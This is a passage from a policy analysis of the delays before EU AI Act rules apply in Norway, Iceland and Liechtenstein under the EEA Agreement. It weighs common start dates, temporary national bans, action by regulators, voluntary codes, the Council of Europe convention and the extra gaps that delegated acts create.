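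For a law as demanding as the AI Act to apply on the same date in the EU and its EEA partner states, either the partners must give up some of their steps or the EU must wait for them. Such a law needs roughly 15 to 18 months to get through the EEA procedure, but the EU left less than seven months between publishing the AI Act and applying its bans. If it had left 18 months, the bans would have started in January 2026. About 450 million people in the EU would have waited eleven months longer so that six million people in the three partner states could have the bans up to two years sooner. Measured in person-months, the added delay in the EU would have been more than thirty times the delay avoided in the partner states.

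A common start date makes more sense when the rule is not urgent and a mismatch between jurisdictions would cause trouble, as with product standards. For urgent bans, the source jurisdiction should probably act without waiting for the others.

### Temporary bans and existing regulators

A receiving jurisdiction can act on its own while it waits. This does not reduce democratic control, because its own government or parliament makes the decision. Norway's planned ban on AI glasses in selected places is an example.

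A temporary ban aimed at employers and schools in Norway would probably be much easier to adopt than one aimed at online services. EEA rules on electronic commerce limit what Norway can demand of online services based in other EEA countries, and another EU directive normally makes a government that has notified a draft rule on products or online services wait three months before adopting it. A ban on employers and schools probably avoids both problems, since it regulates how they treat workers and pupils. It would also cover the organisations least likely to follow the AI Act voluntarily. The Storting could forbid emotion recognition at work in a short amendment to Norway's labour law and have the amendment lapse on the day the AI Act takes effect in Norway.

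Regulators can sometimes act under existing law instead of waiting for a new one. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, until the company made changes. In July 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising at them without valid consent. It imposed a penalty of one million kroner a day from 14 August and took the case to the European Data Protection Board. On 27 October, 105 days after the Norwegian decision, the board told Ireland's regulator to impose a ban across all thirty EEA countries. Norway is a small state outside the EU, but its regulator could prompt this wider ban because the GDPR already applied in Norway and gave the regulator a route into the EU's own procedure.

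Guidance is even quicker to issue, but weaker. Norway's data protection authority could publish its view that permanent mood scores for workers are nearly always unlawful. That would settle doubts for most employers and give workers something to cite in a complaint. It would also reduce *u* in the exposure estimate, the share of uses that no other law covers. However, the guidance would not apply to companies that only sell the software.

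### Voluntary commitments and international agreements

For the most capable models, much of the protection in a receiving jurisdiction comes from commitments developers have made to the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

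Under that chapter, developers of the largest models should assess severe risks before release, set limits on the risk they will accept, and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it is involved in a death. Norwegians benefit from the risk assessments because they use the same models. But the reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. Norway's future AI regulator has no right to receive them until the Act applies there, and it cannot hold a company to the code.

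Shared alerts could partly fill this gap. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Such a commitment needs no legislation, so a country could join within weeks. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A regulator that receives an alert learns that something has gone wrong but gains no power to intervene. Alerts would have helped little in the Grok scandal, because the images were public from the start and regulators differed mainly in what their laws let them do.

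The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a binding alternative. Its convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Norway, Iceland, the UK, the United States and the EU signed that day. The convention requires governments to ensure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, and that people have effective remedies when it does not. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's duties or take other suitable measures. The convention does not ban any uses of AI itself, but states must consider whether some need a ban or moratorium.

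The treaty is also slow to take effect. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. A state that ratified it and did nothing else would still lack nearly every specific rule in the AI Act. It would be most useful to a country like Norway in areas the EEA Agreement doesn't cover, such as policing, where the AI Act's limits may never apply through the usual process of incorporation into that agreement.

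### When flexible rules create more windows

The AI Act lets the Commission keep some of the law's details up to date through delegated acts, which the Commission writes itself and which the European Parliament or the Council can block but not amend. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, within the fields the list already covers, and adjust the computing threshold for the largest models. This lets the EU update its rules faster. But each delegated act must be incorporated into the EEA Agreement separately, so more updates also create more periods when a rule applies in the EU but not yet in the EEA's non-EU members.

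Suppose the Act already applies in all thirty countries and the Commission decides to add AI that sets the price of home insurance. (The present list covers life and health insurance.)

| Date | In the EU | In the three EEA EFTA states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | The Commission adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council | EFTA starts its review from the preliminary text |
| Late April | The Parliament and the Council consider whether to object | The experts' six weeks end without an objection |
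| 1 June | The three months for objections end, and the EU publishes the act | The EFTA Secretariat drafts a decision |
| 1 July | The new duties apply | The draft is with the Commission |
| September | – | The Joint Committee adopts the decision |

The window lasts between two and three months if nothing goes wrong. If the insurance rule took nine months, as the crypto-assets technical standard did, it would arrive in December, after a five-month window, and Norway might still have to amend its own regulations.

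The average number of windows open at any time is

**Open windows = updates per year × average length of a window in years**

If a flexible law is updated four times a year and each update takes five months to take effect across the border, one or two updates are always pending there. If legislators instead amended a rigid law once every five years, and each amendment took two years to take effect across the border, an average of 0.4 amendments would be pending. A company in Norway would find it harder to know which version of the law applied under the flexible design.

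More windows do not necessarily mean more harm, though. The delegated act gives people in the EU the new insurance rule in July and Norwegians the same rule a few months later. Without it, both would wait years for an amendment. Counting open windows would make the rigid law look better only because its source had not changed.

Some updates remove duties. If the Commission raised the computing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would lose its extra obligations in the EU but keep them for some months in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Norwegians would have stronger protection on paper, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority might have to enforce rules that the AI Office had dropped.

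The Omnibus has already created a case of this kind. It moves the safety requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation, which applies in the EU from 20 January 2027 according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The Cabinet Office expects the AI requirements by 2 August 2028, and only for machinery that uses AI for a safety function and already needs an outside assessment. So even if Norway applies the AI Act from January 2028, a new window could open for AI in machinery that August. If the Commission adopted the delegated act on 1 March 2028 and incorporation took nine months, the window would last four months.

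Northern Ireland will receive amendments to the Machinery Regulation automatically, subject to the brake. The EEA could similarly apply each update to lists and thresholds at once, and let it lapse if any of the three parliaments objected within six months. Each parliament would keep a veto, but inaction would no longer keep a rule out.

### The case against speed

A small state without a vote in Brussels may be able to change a law only at incorporation. The minimum wage directive shows how useful the room for manoeuvre that Frommelt described can be. Denmark and Sweden, which share Norway's preference for leaving pay to unions and employers, voted against the directive as EU members and lost. Denmark then challenged it in the EU's Court of Justice, which struck out two provisions in November 2025 and upheld the rest. Norway had no vote but avoided the whole directive by keeping it out of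 the EEA Agreement. It would not have had that option under an automatic system with no check on relevance.

Close alignment can also prevent a country from trying something better. The Northern Ireland Assembly Research and Information Service (2025) warned that extensive alignment with the EU could limit the UK's freedom to develop its own rules, and named AI as an example. This objection is stronger for AI than for phone chargers, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work. If thirty countries apply the same untested rule on the same day, they all share its mistakes and have no neighbour without the rule to compare themselves with.

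Supporters of faster takeover can reply that a gap is a useful experiment only if someone measures what happens on both sides of it. No Norwegian authority is counting the mood-scoring systems in use while the AI Act is delayed. A country that wants to learn from a comparison could instead run a trial with a fixed end date. Automatic takeover also spreads corrections as quickly as mistakes. A state dynamically aligned with the AI Act would have received the Omnibus's postponement in July 2026 without passing new legislation.

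The objection about losing a chance to adapt is harder to answer. EFTA's experts can comment while the Commission is drafting, when changes are easier for everyone, but a right to comment is much weaker than a right to refuse. The best reply is that governments don't need to adopt every rule at the same speed. The minimum wage directive conflicted with the Norwegian model of working life, but no Norwegian government has argued that employers should be free to score their workers' moods. The ministry's list of obstacles to the AI Act is about supervisors, police powers and the scope of the agreement. The three states are using almost none of the freedom that the delay gives them on the bans.
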